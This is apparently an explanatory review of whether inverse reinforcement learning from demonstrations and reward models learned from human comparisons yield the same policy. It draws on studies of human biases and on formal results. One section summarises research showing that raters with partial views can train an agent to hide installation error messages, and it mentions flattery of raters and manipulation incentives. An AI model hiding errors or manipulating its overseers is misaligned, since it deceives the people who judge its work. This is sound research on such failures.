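The potential Φ can be any number in each state, as long as it is zero in states where the task ends. In effect, an agent gains a state's potential when it arrives and loses the same amount when it leaves. Suppose the driver can go home over a bridge or through a tunnel. For simplicity, let γ be 1, and let Φ be 5 at the bridge and 0 everywhere else.

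| Part of the drive | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Work to bridge | −4 | −4 + 5 = 1 |
| Bridge to home | −6 | −6 − 5 = −11 |
| **Whole bridge route** | **−10** | **−10** |
| Work to tunnel | −7 | −7 |
| Tunnel to home | −4 | −4 |
| **Whole tunnel route** | **−11** | **−11** |

The shaped reward function gives a high reward for reaching the bridge and a large penalty for leaving it, but each route's total reward stays the same. With β = 1, the driver takes the bridge 73% of the time under either reward function, and a machine trained on either one always takes it. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping does not change the best policy in any environment.

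Comparisons of clips can resolve this ambiguity. If the driver sees only the first part of each route, they will prefer the bridge clip 95% of the time under the true rewards and 99.97% of the time under the shaped ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited noisy comparisons between clips of every length determine the reward of every step possible in the environment. If the person compares only complete trajectories, their choices cannot rule out some potential shaping.

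The other ambiguity in demonstrations is how the person values each outcome when the result depends on luck, and it can cause serious errors. Suppose the motorway is clear on half of all days, when the drive is worth −10, and jammed on the other half, when it is worth −30. Its average of −20 beats the side streets, which are always worth −22. A learner that watches the driver choose can work out the average but not the separate values of clear and jammed days. Rewards of −35 for a clear road and −5 for a jam would produce the same choices.

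Then roadworks raise the chance of a jam to 90%. The motorway's true average falls to −28, so the side streets are now better. But a learner that had settled on −35 for a clear drive and −5 for a jammed one calculates an average of −8 and keeps using the motorway. A learner that had seen the driver compare recordings of clear and jammed drives would have learned that jams are worse, and would switch. So the two cars, which took the same road before the roadworks, now take different ones, even though the driver has no biases.

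Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever the probabilities of the next state have changed, the reward such a learner expects from an action could be any number. Their proof assumes that the reward can depend on the next state. They also point out that neither kind of data gives any guarantee if most states in the new environment were absent from the old one.

A person's random errors help the learner, because their frequency shows how much better one option is than another. A driver who never errs always takes the route worth −10, which shows only that this route is best. If roadworks then make it worse by 1.5, a learner trained on an erring driver's choices can infer that the route worth −11 is now better, while one trained on the perfect driver's choices can't.

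For judgements, a lack of errors can lead the learner to the wrong policy even in the original environment. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking because its average is 0.5. If the prize were 9, the average would be −0.5 and the safe option would be better. But a perfect judge of outcomes ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the learner can't tell from the rankings whether to gamble. A perfect demonstrator would show whether the gamble is worth taking by accepting or refusing it.

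If the judge makes Boltzmann errors, a learner can get the answer from the comparisons. At β = 1, the judge would mistakenly prefer the safe outcome to winning about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11, and once in 8,100 if it is 9. A learner would need tens of thousands of comparisons of this one pair to tell which prize it is, so a guarantee that assumes unlimited data can be of little use in practice.

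Comparing clips of equal length also can't reveal a constant added to every step's reward. This is harmless when every trajectory has the same length, but many tasks end as soon as the agent succeeds. Knox and colleagues consider an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If the learner infers a gain of 1 point per step instead, it fits the comparisons equally well, but the best policy becomes avoiding the goal forever. Demonstrations rule this out, because a person who wanted to avoid the goal wouldn't keep walking to it. Researchers often make every trajectory the same length when they learn from comparisons, and Knox and colleagues suspect this problem is part of the reason.

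### What a comparison measures

So far the judge has valued each clip by its summed reward, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how good the decisions in a clip are. They define the regret of a clip as

regret = Σₜ [ V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) ]

V\*(s) is the most total reward that an agent can expect from state s onwards, and Q\*(s, a), as before, is the total if it takes action a first. Each term is therefore the cost of one decision compared with the best decision available at that moment. The judge prefers the clip with less regret, so regret takes the place of summed reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, with a minus sign:

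P(clip 1 beats clip 2) = exp(−regret₁) / (exp(−regret₁) + exp(−regret₂))

Suppose a car loses 1 point for every minute it drives. In one clip, it drives towards home for two minutes, and in the other, it drives directly away from home for two minutes. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the summed-reward formula predicts that a judge will pick each clip half the time. But driving away adds four minutes to the car's trip home, two for driving away and two for driving back. The regret is therefore 4 in the second clip and 0 in the first, so the regret formula predicts that the judge will pick the first clip 98% of the time.

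The formulas can also favour opposite clips. In another example from Knox and colleagues, one car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. Another car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape reduces its reward, so the first car has the higher sum, but the second car made the better decisions. The two formulas agree when both clips start in the same place, run until the task ends and involve no chance events.

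Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify the best policies, with or without random errors. A clip's regret is zero if every action in it is optimal and positive otherwise. The optimal clips are therefore exactly those that no other clip beats more often than not, and they show which actions are best in each state. The proof covers the gamble and the task with a goal, where comparisons based on summed reward can fail.

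A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses actions according to Q\*, with probabilities that depend only on how far each action falls short of the best one. That shortfall is the regret of a single step. A learner would therefore get the same information from unlimited demonstrations as from unlimited noisy comparisons of single steps by a person who judges by regret. Both would leave the same uncertainty about luck, so the learner could make the same mistake about the motorway. A person who judges by summed reward gives the learner more information to use when the environment changes.

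A learner might also get the judge wrong, and assume summed reward when the person judges by regret. It will then treat each step's regret, with a minus sign, as the reward for that step. If nothing happens by chance, this equals

R(s, a, s′) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s)

This is potential shaping with V\* as the potential and γ = 1, so the best policy stays the same despite the mistake, as long as the learner gets the overall level of reward right. When chance does matter, the learner can again go wrong if the odds change.

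Knox and colleagues built a game to find out how people judge. In the game, a van makes a delivery on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50. Each move subtracts 1 or 2 points depending on the road surface, coins add 1 point, and roadblocks subtract 1. The team recruited people online and taught them these values as sums of money. Participants practised driving the van and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the team had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

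Because the researchers knew the true rewards, they could test each formula. They measured the average loss on comparisons they had held back, where lower is better. Guessing gives 0.69, summed reward gave 0.62 and regret gave 0.57. Summed reward typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 54%, and regret about 57%, so regret fitted better but neither formula predicted people very well. Where a clip started and ended influenced people's answers even among pairs with the same difference in summed reward (rank correlations of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001).

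The team then hid the true rewards and used each formula to infer them from the comparisons. With at least 181 comparisons, both formulas always produced a near-optimal policy. With about 18 to 91 comparisons, the regret formula did so more often. The data included a second batch of comparisons that the team had collected solely to improve the summed-reward formula's results. Without that batch, the summed-reward formula produced policies that were worse than moving at random.

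The game tests how people turn a known reward function into judgements, which is what a baseline needs to test, but it doesn't measure the preferences they already had. The results suggest that a learner's choice of formula can change the policy even when the person's reward function stays the same, mostly when data are scarce.

### Changing how people judge

How people compare clips also depends on what researchers ask them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (latest version April 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues used the same kind of delivery game to move people towards one formula or the other. The participants always learned the same rewards, so any change in their answers came from how they applied those rewards.

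In one experiment, about 40 people saw each clip's summed reward, about 40 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. Seeing either number moved people's answers significantly towards the matching formula (p < 0.01), and the reward functions learned from those answers produced near-optimal policies more often. Outside an experiment, though, nobody could show people these numbers without already knowing the reward function.

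The team also taught people to calculate either regret or summed reward, with ten people in each group. Each group's preferences again moved towards the formula it had learned (p < 0.01). Compared with no training, training in regret led to better policies, but training in summed reward led to worse ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse policies to the identifiability problems of summed reward. A judge can therefore match the learner's assumptions more closely and still leave it with a worse policy.

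When people trained on the delivery game and then judged clips from a different game, only the summed-reward training significantly affected their answers. The researchers suspect that calculating regret in an unfamiliar game tired people out. But even untrained people's answers fit the regret formula better than the answers of people trained in summed reward fit the summed-reward formula, so regret training had less room to improve the fit.

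The simplest change was to the wording of the question. One group of nine people answered "Which path do you prefer?", another answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about immediate outcomes shifted answers slightly but significantly towards summed reward (p < 0.05), while asking about decision-making produced no significant shift.

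A further experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that a good decision could have a bad outcome. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people count luck as well as decisions. Instead, it shifted them significantly towards regret, which ignores luck. Each group had nine or ten people, so these results are tentative, but they are a reason to be cautious when comparing someone's behaviour with their judgements. A disagreement between the two might disappear if the same person were asked a different question.

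### What happens with limited data

Simulations can show how far the methods diverge with limited data, because a program can supply both kinds of evidence from one reward function. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) did this for six kinds of feedback, including comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and corrections. They used ten environments: six simulated bodies that learn to move, one robot arm and three driving tasks. In each environment, they took 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps from agents at different stages of training. A simulated judge compared clips by their true reward, and previously trained expert agents supplied the demonstrations.

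For the simulated bodies, the reward functions learned from comparisons correlated strongly with the true reward, while those learned from demonstrations and corrections correlated least. Metz and colleagues attribute this to demonstrations and corrections coming from the experts' behaviour and not directly from the true reward.

Metz and colleagues found no strong relationship between how well a learned reward correlated with the true one and how well the resulting agent performed. Demonstrations produced the best policy of any feedback type for the simulated swimmer. They also produced a nearly expert policy for the humanoid, although the reward learned from them had a low correlation with the true reward. For Ant, a four-legged body, the learned rewards correlated strongly with the true ones, but the agents performed poorly.

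Potential shaping can lower the correlation between two reward functions without changing the best policy. In the bridge and tunnel example, the true and shaped rewards for the four parts of the drive have a correlation of only 0.74, and a larger potential would lower it further. A low correlation between two learned reward functions is therefore poor evidence that the policies differ.

However, the experiment isn't a clean comparison of IRL with preference-based reward modelling. Metz and colleagues paired each demonstration with a clip of random behaviour and trained the reward model to prefer the demonstration, whereas standard IRL would have compared the demonstration with everything the expert could have done.

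*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a baseline for an unbiased person. The simulated person gives Boltzmann-rational demonstrations and judges clips with the Bradley–Terry formula, using the same true reward for both. The learner interprets each type of feedback with the matching formula and infers a range of plausible rewards, not a single estimate. The tests include three small grids and three standard control tasks: swinging up a jointed pendulum (Acrobot), balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander).

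In the main test, the learner received 64 comparisons or one demonstration on the grids, 256 comparisons or four demonstrations on Acrobot and CartPole, and 256 comparisons or 32 demonstrations on LunarLander. In a second test, each method received 64 pieces of feedback, or 256 on LunarLander. A score of 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward, and 0 matches random actions. Scores can exceed 100 because training on the true reward doesn't always find the best policy.

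| Task | Comparisons, main test | Demonstrations, main test | Comparisons, equal budget | Demonstrations, equal budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 59.0 | 45.4 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 70.0 | 60.7 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 99.6 |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 47.5 | 115.7 |

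The two methods recovered different policies from the same unbiased simulated person on at least two tasks, since policies with clearly different scores must behave differently. In both tests, policies learned from comparisons scored clearly higher on the grid with a trap, and policies learned from demonstrations scored clearly higher on LunarLander. On the other two grids, demonstrations led in the main test and comparisons led with equal budgets, but the equal-budget scores are uncertain by about 10 points either way. Even with equal budgets, a person would usually need longer to give a demonstration than to answer a comparison.

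Baur and colleagues also measured the distance between each learned reward function and the true one on the grids, ignoring differences due to potential shaping, scaling and added constants. In the main test, the reward functions learned from comparisons were closer to the true one on all three grids, although demonstrations produced the better policy on two. On the grid with a cliff, the distance was 0.614 for comparisons and 0.651 for demonstrations. A perfect match would have a distance of zero, so both methods were still far from the limit that the theorems describe.

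The maps of learned rewards suggest why the two methods make different errors. Demonstrations made the learner confident about rewards along the expert's path but left it uncertain about large areas elsewhere. Comparisons covered more of the grid, but the learner sometimes gave high rewards to places that agents merely passed through often. An experiment with real people would therefore need a control, such as a simulated unbiased person who gives the same amounts of both kinds of feedback on the same tasks. Without one, a gap as large as the 68 points on LunarLander could be mistaken for evidence of bias.

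These scores also depend on the learner having an accurate estimate of how noisy the feedback is. When the simulated person erred far more often than estimated, though still randomly rather than systematically, the score on the grid with a cliff fell from 59.2 to 46.9 for comparisons and from 80.4 to 15.0 for demonstrations.

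## How can one person's biases lead the two methods to different policies?

The simulated people in those tests made only random errors. Real people also have biases, which consistently shift their choices away from what would best serve their own reward function. If someone is biased only when acting, or only when judging, and the learner doesn't allow for it, the two methods can train machines that do opposite things. Whether they do depends on how strong the bias is and how close the options are in reward.

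### Impatience at the wheel

Suppose a driver passes a burger restaurant on the way home. Stopping is worth 6 to the driver, right away. Driving home is worth 10, but only later in the evening, when the family has dinner together. Driving home is therefore better by 4.

At the wheel, the driver counts later rewards at half their value, so going on feels as if it were worth only 5. With β = 1, the probability of stopping is

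exp(6) / (exp(6) + exp(5)) = 0.73

An IRL algorithm that does not account for impatience uses this frequency to infer a reward function in which stopping is better by 1. A car trained on that reward function stops at the restaurant every evening.

At the weekend, the same driver compares recordings of two finished evenings. Both rewards are now in the past, so the driver values both in full and prefers the evening without the burger with probability 0.98. A reward model fitted to these comparisons scores driving on 4 higher than stopping, and a car trained on it never stops for the burger.

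A weaker bias would not make the policies differ. If the driver counted later rewards at 70%, going on would feel worth 7, and they would go on 73% of the time. IRL would still underestimate the advantage of going on, as 1 instead of 4, but both cars would drive home. The policies differ only when the driver counts later rewards at less than 60%.

The timing of the person's actions or judgments also matters. Suppose the driver chooses a route in the morning, and one route avoids the restaurant. Both rewards are in the future, so they feel like 3 and 5, and the driver avoids the restaurant with probability 0.88. Choosing a route is an action too, so an IRL algorithm that learned from the morning choices would train a car that goes home. If the recordings instead end before dinner, a judge who adds up only the rewards in the clips prefers stopping more than 99% of the time, and both cars stop.

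A learner that knew about the bias could recover the true rewards from actions alone by combining the two sets of choices. The evening choices show that the burger is worth 1 more than half the dinner, and the morning choices show that half the dinner is worth 2 more than half the burger. The only values that satisfy both conditions are 6 for the burger and 10 for the dinner.

### Misjudging a recording

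A person can also make errors when judging recordings. Suppose they score a recording by averaging its most intense moment and its last one, which psychologists call the peak–end rule. One drive has four stretches worth 0, 9, −8 and 0, perhaps an exhilarating open road followed by a near miss. Another is mildly pleasant throughout, with four stretches worth 2 each. The first drive is worth 1 in total and the second is worth 8, but the person scores them 4.5 and 2, and prefers the first with probability 0.92.

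If the same person weights every stretch properly when acting, they choose the pleasant drive more than 99.9% of the time. IRL then correctly infers that the pleasant drive is better by 7, while the reward model infers that the other drive is better by 2.5.

Because the reward model adds up rewards along the drive, the error in the person's answers has to appear in the reward for at least one stretch. If the rewards for the other stretches were correct, the reward for the near miss would have to be +1.5 to fit those answers. Training a car on that reward would encourage it to seek out near misses.

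### When the policies split

The two methods can also produce the same wrong policy. Suppose the driver judges each recorded evening by imagining living through it from the start, and so again counts dinner at half its value. Both methods then infer that stopping is better by 1, and both cars stop.

Random errors alone often leave the policy unchanged. Suppose the driver values dinner fully but acts carelessly, with β = 0.25, and so goes on 73% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 estimates the advantage of going on as 1 instead of 4, but the estimate is still positive, so its car still goes home.

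Carelessness can change the policy when it affects some choices more than others. Suppose this driver is careless about dinner but careful about roads, and a quiet road is better than a busy one by 2. The learner infers an advantage of 1 for dinner and 2 for the quiet road. If only the busy road gets the car home in time for dinner, the car takes the quiet road, and the driver misses a dinner worth twice as much to them as the quiet road.

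| The person's error | True advantage of the better option | Learned from actions | Learned from judgements | Trained policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts later reward at half when acting | 4 | −1 | 4 | Differ |
| Judges by peak and end | 7 | 7 | −2.5 | Differ |
| Counts later reward at half in both channels | 4 | −1 | −1 | Same, both wrong |
| Is careless when acting | 4 | 1 | 4 | Same, both right |

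Each learned advantage is the true advantage, Δ, plus whatever part of the person's error the human model fails to remove. If that leftover error is b_act for actions and b_judge for judgements, the two policies differ on a choice between two options when

Δ + b_act and Δ + b_judge have opposite signs.

The two machines will choose differently only if one of the leftover errors favours the worse option by more than the better option's true advantage. In the restaurant example, b_act is −5 and b_judge is 0. In a longer task with many choices, the machines will behave differently only if they reach a choice that the bias is strong enough to flip. If they disagree when there are two options, one machine is right and the other is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. With three or more options, they can disagree and both be wrong.

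These examples assume that the person has a certain bias in one channel but not in the other. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people are like that, though mostly for reasons unrelated to training machines.

### Choosing a bet and putting a price on it

The same person can rank two options one way when choosing between them and the other way when pricing them. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed this in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, using pairs of bets with similar average payoffs. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Each is worth about $3.95 on average.

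In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Every time they had chosen the safer bet, 127 of the students later put a higher price on the long shot. Most students (83%) never made the opposite reversal. The students reported equally strong preferences for the choices they later reversed and the ones they didn't, so they weren't simply indifferent.

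Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether random slips could explain the results if each person had one true preference, but no rate of slips fitted. The effect also persisted in a further experiment where 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for real winnings, after the experimenter had reminded them of their earlier answers and asked for a final decision. Six reversed every time they had chosen the safer bet, and five did so some of the time. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among casino customers in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average.

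Their explanation is that people set prices and make choices in different ways. Someone setting a price starts from the amount they could win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little. Someone choosing can compare the two bets feature by feature. An experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this. The size of the possible losses affected only people's choices, and the size of the possible wins affected only their prices.

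A machine trained on these students' choices would tend to play safe, and one trained on their prices would go for long shots. This is good evidence that b can depend on how a person expresses a preference. It is weaker evidence that b differs between demonstrations and comparisons, because picking one of two bets is much like picking one of two clips. Lichtenstein and Slovic had earlier found that ratings of a bet's attractiveness, like choices, depend mainly on the probabilities. Their results therefore show a difference between pricing and other kinds of judgement more clearly than a difference between judging and acting.

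It is also debatable which answer was the mistake. The experimenter interviewed 11 of the students who had played for money and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three did so only after seeing how the experimenter could keep taking their points by selling them the long shot at their own high price, swapping it for the safer bet they preferred, and buying that bet back at their own low price. The other two insisted that both answers reflected how they felt.

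How people learn the odds can also matter. In a 2004 experiment by the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues, people chose between a guaranteed payoff of 3 and an 80% chance of 4. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 88% of those who learned them by sampling outcomes. People tend to give rare outcomes too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn from experience, partly because a small sample often contains no rare outcomes. A driver learns from experience how often the motorway jams, as does a judge who watches recordings of drives. A judge who reads a written summary instead might rank the same routes differently.

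### Remembering an experience

The evidence for the peak–end rule comes mainly from people judging episodes in their own past. In a 1993 experiment, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another trial, the same people did this and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly but stayed unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, about two-thirds chose the longer one, which involved more pain in total but ended less painfully.

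This supports the idea that people judge a finished episode by something other than its total. But it undermines the assumption that the same person would act without the bias, because the participants were choosing what to go through next. A driver who picks today's route by remembering earlier drives could make the same error as a judge watching recordings. Both methods would then learn the error, and the two cars would choose the same routes. The person's driving and judgments are more likely to differ when they make decisions moment by moment at the wheel but evaluate the whole drive afterwards. In clips of one or two seconds, like those Christiano and colleagues used, the peak and the end can hardly be different moments.

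### Choosing for now and choosing for later

The bias in the restaurant example has stronger support. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees at their workplaces in Amsterdam. The employees chose between apples, bananas, chocolate bars, crisps and nuts for a snack they would receive in a week. A week later, the researchers came back with all the snacks and asked what each person wanted right then, without mentioning the earlier choice.

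About half the employees had chosen fruit in advance. When the moment came, between 62% and 82% of them switched to an unhealthy snack, depending on the time of day when they made each choice. Of those who had chosen an unhealthy snack in advance, no more than 8% in any group switched to fruit.

The time of day mattered because it determined how hungry people were. Among employees choosing a snack for just after lunch on another day, 26% picked an unhealthy one if they had just eaten when they chose, compared with 44% if they were hungry. So a person's state while judging can affect their answer even when the judgement is about another day. If raters compared clips of a robot cook before lunch, the reward model might learn something different than it would from the same raters after lunch.

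The pattern also appears in ordinary shopping. Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, ran experiments in two grocery delivery programmes and found substantial differences between what people ordered in advance and what they chose on the spot. About half of the customers accepted an offer to commit to their advance order. Those whose choices changed most were less likely to accept, which suggests that they didn't know how much their choices would change. Milkman (2009), in *Studies of Intrapersonal Conflict and its Implications*, found in the records of an online DVD rental company that customers waited longer to watch films they felt they should see than films they wanted to see, although experience with the service reduced the effect.

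However, none of these studies compares actions with judgements. Both snack choices were requests for real snacks, and renting a film is as much an action as watching it. The studies show that people choose differently for now than for later. The two methods will learn different preferences if the demonstrations record decisions made in the moment and the judgements are made when the choice isn't immediate, as in the restaurant example. The difference might be reversed if the IRL algorithm were trained on weekly grocery orders and the reward model on ratings that people give when they are hungry.

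Calling the immediate choice a bias also assumes that the earlier one shows what the person really wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) question this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their example, Alice asks an AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. In their formal model, a person's evaluation of an action depends on both what happens and their state of mind at that moment, including their beliefs and emotions, so the person has a different reward function in each state of mind. If no single policy is best under all of these reward functions, somebody has to decide which to follow, because the mathematics alone doesn't determine it.

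On this view, a machine trained on Alice's advance instructions and another trained on her evening orders could behave differently even if neither had learned anything false. Carroll and colleagues see risks in both approaches. A machine that keeps optimising the judgements a person gave at the start may hold them to preferences they would otherwise have outgrown. A machine that tries to satisfy whatever the person wants at each moment has an incentive to manipulate them, as Armstrong described.

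### Are people more impatient in what they do than in what they say?

Sammy Martin's original example was that people discount the future more when they act. One way to test this is to ask people the same questions about delayed money twice, once for real payment and once hypothetically. Madden, Begotka and colleagues (2003) did this with 20 students in *Delay Discounting of Real and Hypothetical Rewards*. The students chose between $10 later and various smaller amounts immediately, at each of eight delays from six hours to a year. In the real condition, each student drew one of their own answers at random and received the reward they had chosen.

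They described each person's answers with the formula

V = A / (1 + kD)

V is what a delayed reward is worth to the person now, A is its amount, D is the delay in days and k measures impatience. For the group's typical answers, k was 0.0044 for real money and 0.0042 for hypothetical money, so $10 in a year was worth about $3.84 now if real and $3.95 if hypothetical. The difference was not significant.

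Madden and colleagues also explain why an earlier review had found steeper discounting of real rewards. The experiments with real money used smaller amounts, which people discount more steeply whether or not the money is real. Their own experiment had only 20 students, who may have remembered their first set of answers, so it could have missed a modest effect. But *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* reports on 2,038 people in Spain, Nigeria and Britain, and rules out differences of more than 0.18 standard deviations on all four of its measures.

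So paying people for their answers changes little. But even when one of their answers would earn them money, these participants only answered questions. They did not have to wait through a delay before choosing again, as a driver does at a red light.

In *Temporal discounting when outcomes are experienced in the moment*, Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues (2021) had 44 students repeatedly choose between seeing an attractive photograph partly covered by lines straight away and waiting up to 25 seconds to see it uncovered. The students also answered standard questions about receiving hypothetical money now or later. Their patience in one task was unrelated to their patience in the other (r = −0.014). The data were about three times as likely if there was no correlation as if there was one.

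On this evidence, a reward model that learned how patiently someone answers questions about money could not be used to predict how patiently they wait. The two channels differ, but not in the way Martin's example describes, because the students weren't generally less patient when they had to wait. If anything, more of them chose the delayed option nearly every time in that task. The rewards also differed, since one task offered photographs after some seconds and the other offered imaginary money. Patt and colleagues point to two earlier studies in which people's patience with real delays correlated with their patience with hypothetical ones. Both used pictures or amounts of money on a screen as the reward, whereas a study that paid out coins on the spot found no correlation.

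The smokers and savers who didn't follow their plans had made those plans for later but were choosing for the present when they acted. The snack experiment found the same gap between two real choices, and the money experiments found almost no gap between real and hypothetical choices at the same delays. Timing therefore explains these cases better than a general difference between what people do and what they say. None of the experiments had people judge recordings of finished behaviour, so it is still a guess that a judge would give later rewards their full value.

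### What the judge doesn't see

Some errors arise only when people judge behaviour. For example, raters may favour a language model's answer because it flatters them. They also often see only part of what the machine did, whereas someone doing a task usually notices more of the consequences.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse what happens when a judge sees only part of what happened. They keep the Bradley–Terry formula but replace the true reward of each clip with the judge's estimate. This estimate is the average total reward over everything that might have happened, weighted by how likely the judge thinks each possibility is after seeing the clip. The judge has no odd tastes and makes only random errors in choosing, so the problem comes from what they believe about the parts they can't see.

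In the paper's main example, an AI agent installs software, and the rater sees only a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the log contains nothing about one of the programs, the rater can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

As an illustration, suppose each attempt works half the time. A successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error is worth −2, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −4 because it takes longer to find. Skipping the program is worth 0. Trying with errors visible is then worth 2 on average, and trying with errors hidden is worth 1.

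Now suppose the rater sees an empty log and thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the agent skipped the program. The rater values the empty log at −0.8, which is better than a visible failure. Hiding errors now appears to be worth 2.6 on average, so the policy with the highest learned reward hides them. Hiding errors would lose its advantage only if the rater thought the chance of a hidden failure was at least 50%.

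A person who installed the software themselves would see the errors and have no reason to hide them. IRL from their demonstrations would more plausibly produce an agent that leaves the messages visible. The two agents would behave differently even though the person wants the same thing in both cases.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, the log shows nothing when an installation succeeds, unless the agent asks for a detailed report that the user would rather not read. A rater who assumes that no output means the agent did nothing will teach it to produce the report every time.

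Lang and colleagues prove that these two failures cover every case in which what the judge sees depends only on what happened, and not on chance. If the trained policy is best by the judge's estimates but not in truth, and no truly best policy looks equally good to the judge, then the trained policy does at least one of two things. It leads the judge to overestimate it more than they would a truly best policy, or it gives up real reward to stop the judge from underestimating it.

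A correct model of what the judge sees and believes is enough to remove the bias only when the judge's answers also identify the rewards that matter. In four simulated versions of the installation examples, standard RLHF never found the best policy. A learner that knew exactly what the simulated judge saw and believed found it in three, though Lang and colleagues put one of those successes down to luck. In the fourth, the judge's answers didn't contain enough information. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so no number of comparisons can show how much the judge would mind the difference.

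### What the judge expects of the machine

Judges also have to guess how well the machine will perform. Knox and colleagues' regret formula assumes that a judge compares each decision with the best one available and imagines perfect behaviour afterwards. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, replace the perfect machine with the one the judge has in mind. Each decision is then worth

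A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the judge expects if the machine takes action a in state s and then carries on as the judge believes it would. V(s) is the total reward the judge expects from state s before knowing which action the machine takes. The judge tends to prefer the clip whose decisions have the higher sum of these values.

Suppose a cliff road is better than the inland road by 2 if the car stays on it, and going over the edge subtracts 100. A judge who thinks the car has a 1% chance of going over expects the cliff road to be better by 1 on average, and prefers it 73% of the time. If the judge thinks the chance is 5%, the judge expects the cliff road to be worse by 3 and prefers it only 5% of the time.

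Even someone with no bias can act one way and prefer that a machine act another, because their skills differ. A driver who trusts their own steering may take the cliff road but prefer that a less skilful machine go inland. Unless an IRL algorithm allows for the difference in skill, its car will copy the driver and take the cliff road, while a car trained on a reward model of the driver's preferences will go inland. The driver's preferences are the better guide if the machine is as clumsy as the driver thinks, but the demonstrations are better if the driver underestimates it.

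Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on how much a judge's wrong beliefs can worsen the trained policy. If the judge compares single steps without random error and the trained policy follows every answer, the loss is at most δ/(1 − γ). Here δ is the largest difference between the judge's estimates of Q and the estimates the judge would make under the beliefs that lead to the best trained policy. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 1, the loss is at most 10.

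They also simulated the problem on a small grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agent unavoidably moved at random some of the time, and the simulated judge assumed a rate for these random moves. A judge who knew the true rate did best at three of the four noise levels. When the agent moved at random half the time, for example, this judge produced an average score of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for a judge who assumed perfect control. The exception was when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, where the judge who assumed perfect control produced 3.11 and the accurate judge 1.47.

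To see whether real people's beliefs affect their answers, the team showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well and another a video of the car drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. After attention checks, the team analyzed 46 people per group, using only the answers they gave with extreme confidence.

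People who had watched the crashes favoured the cautious clips more than people who had watched the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The researchers didn't train a car on the answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the shift in judgements would be large enough to change a policy.

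## How large is the effect in theory and in simulations with known biases?

In theory, a slightly wrong human model can lead a learner to a completely wrong policy, but in simulations of common biases, the error has more often grown gradually with the bias. Researchers can measure this error in a simulation because they choose the person's true reward function and the bias. They cannot measure it for a real person, whose true reward function is unknown.

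### When small errors stay small

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how accurate a human model must be for the inferred reward function to be accurate. The learner is given the form of the reward function but not its parameters, θ. It picks the parameters θ̃ that make the demonstrations most probable under its human model. The reward error is the squared distance between θ̃ and the true parameters, θ*.

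They measured the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the actual probability of the person's action to the probability the model predicts. It is zero when the model is exact. In the restaurant example, a model that ignores the driver's impatience predicts that they will stop for the burger on only 2% of evenings. The divergence is 2.4 if the driver counts later rewards at half their value and stops on 73% of evenings, and 0.5 if the driver counts them at 70% and stops on 27%.

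Hong and colleagues prove that the model error limits the reward error:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

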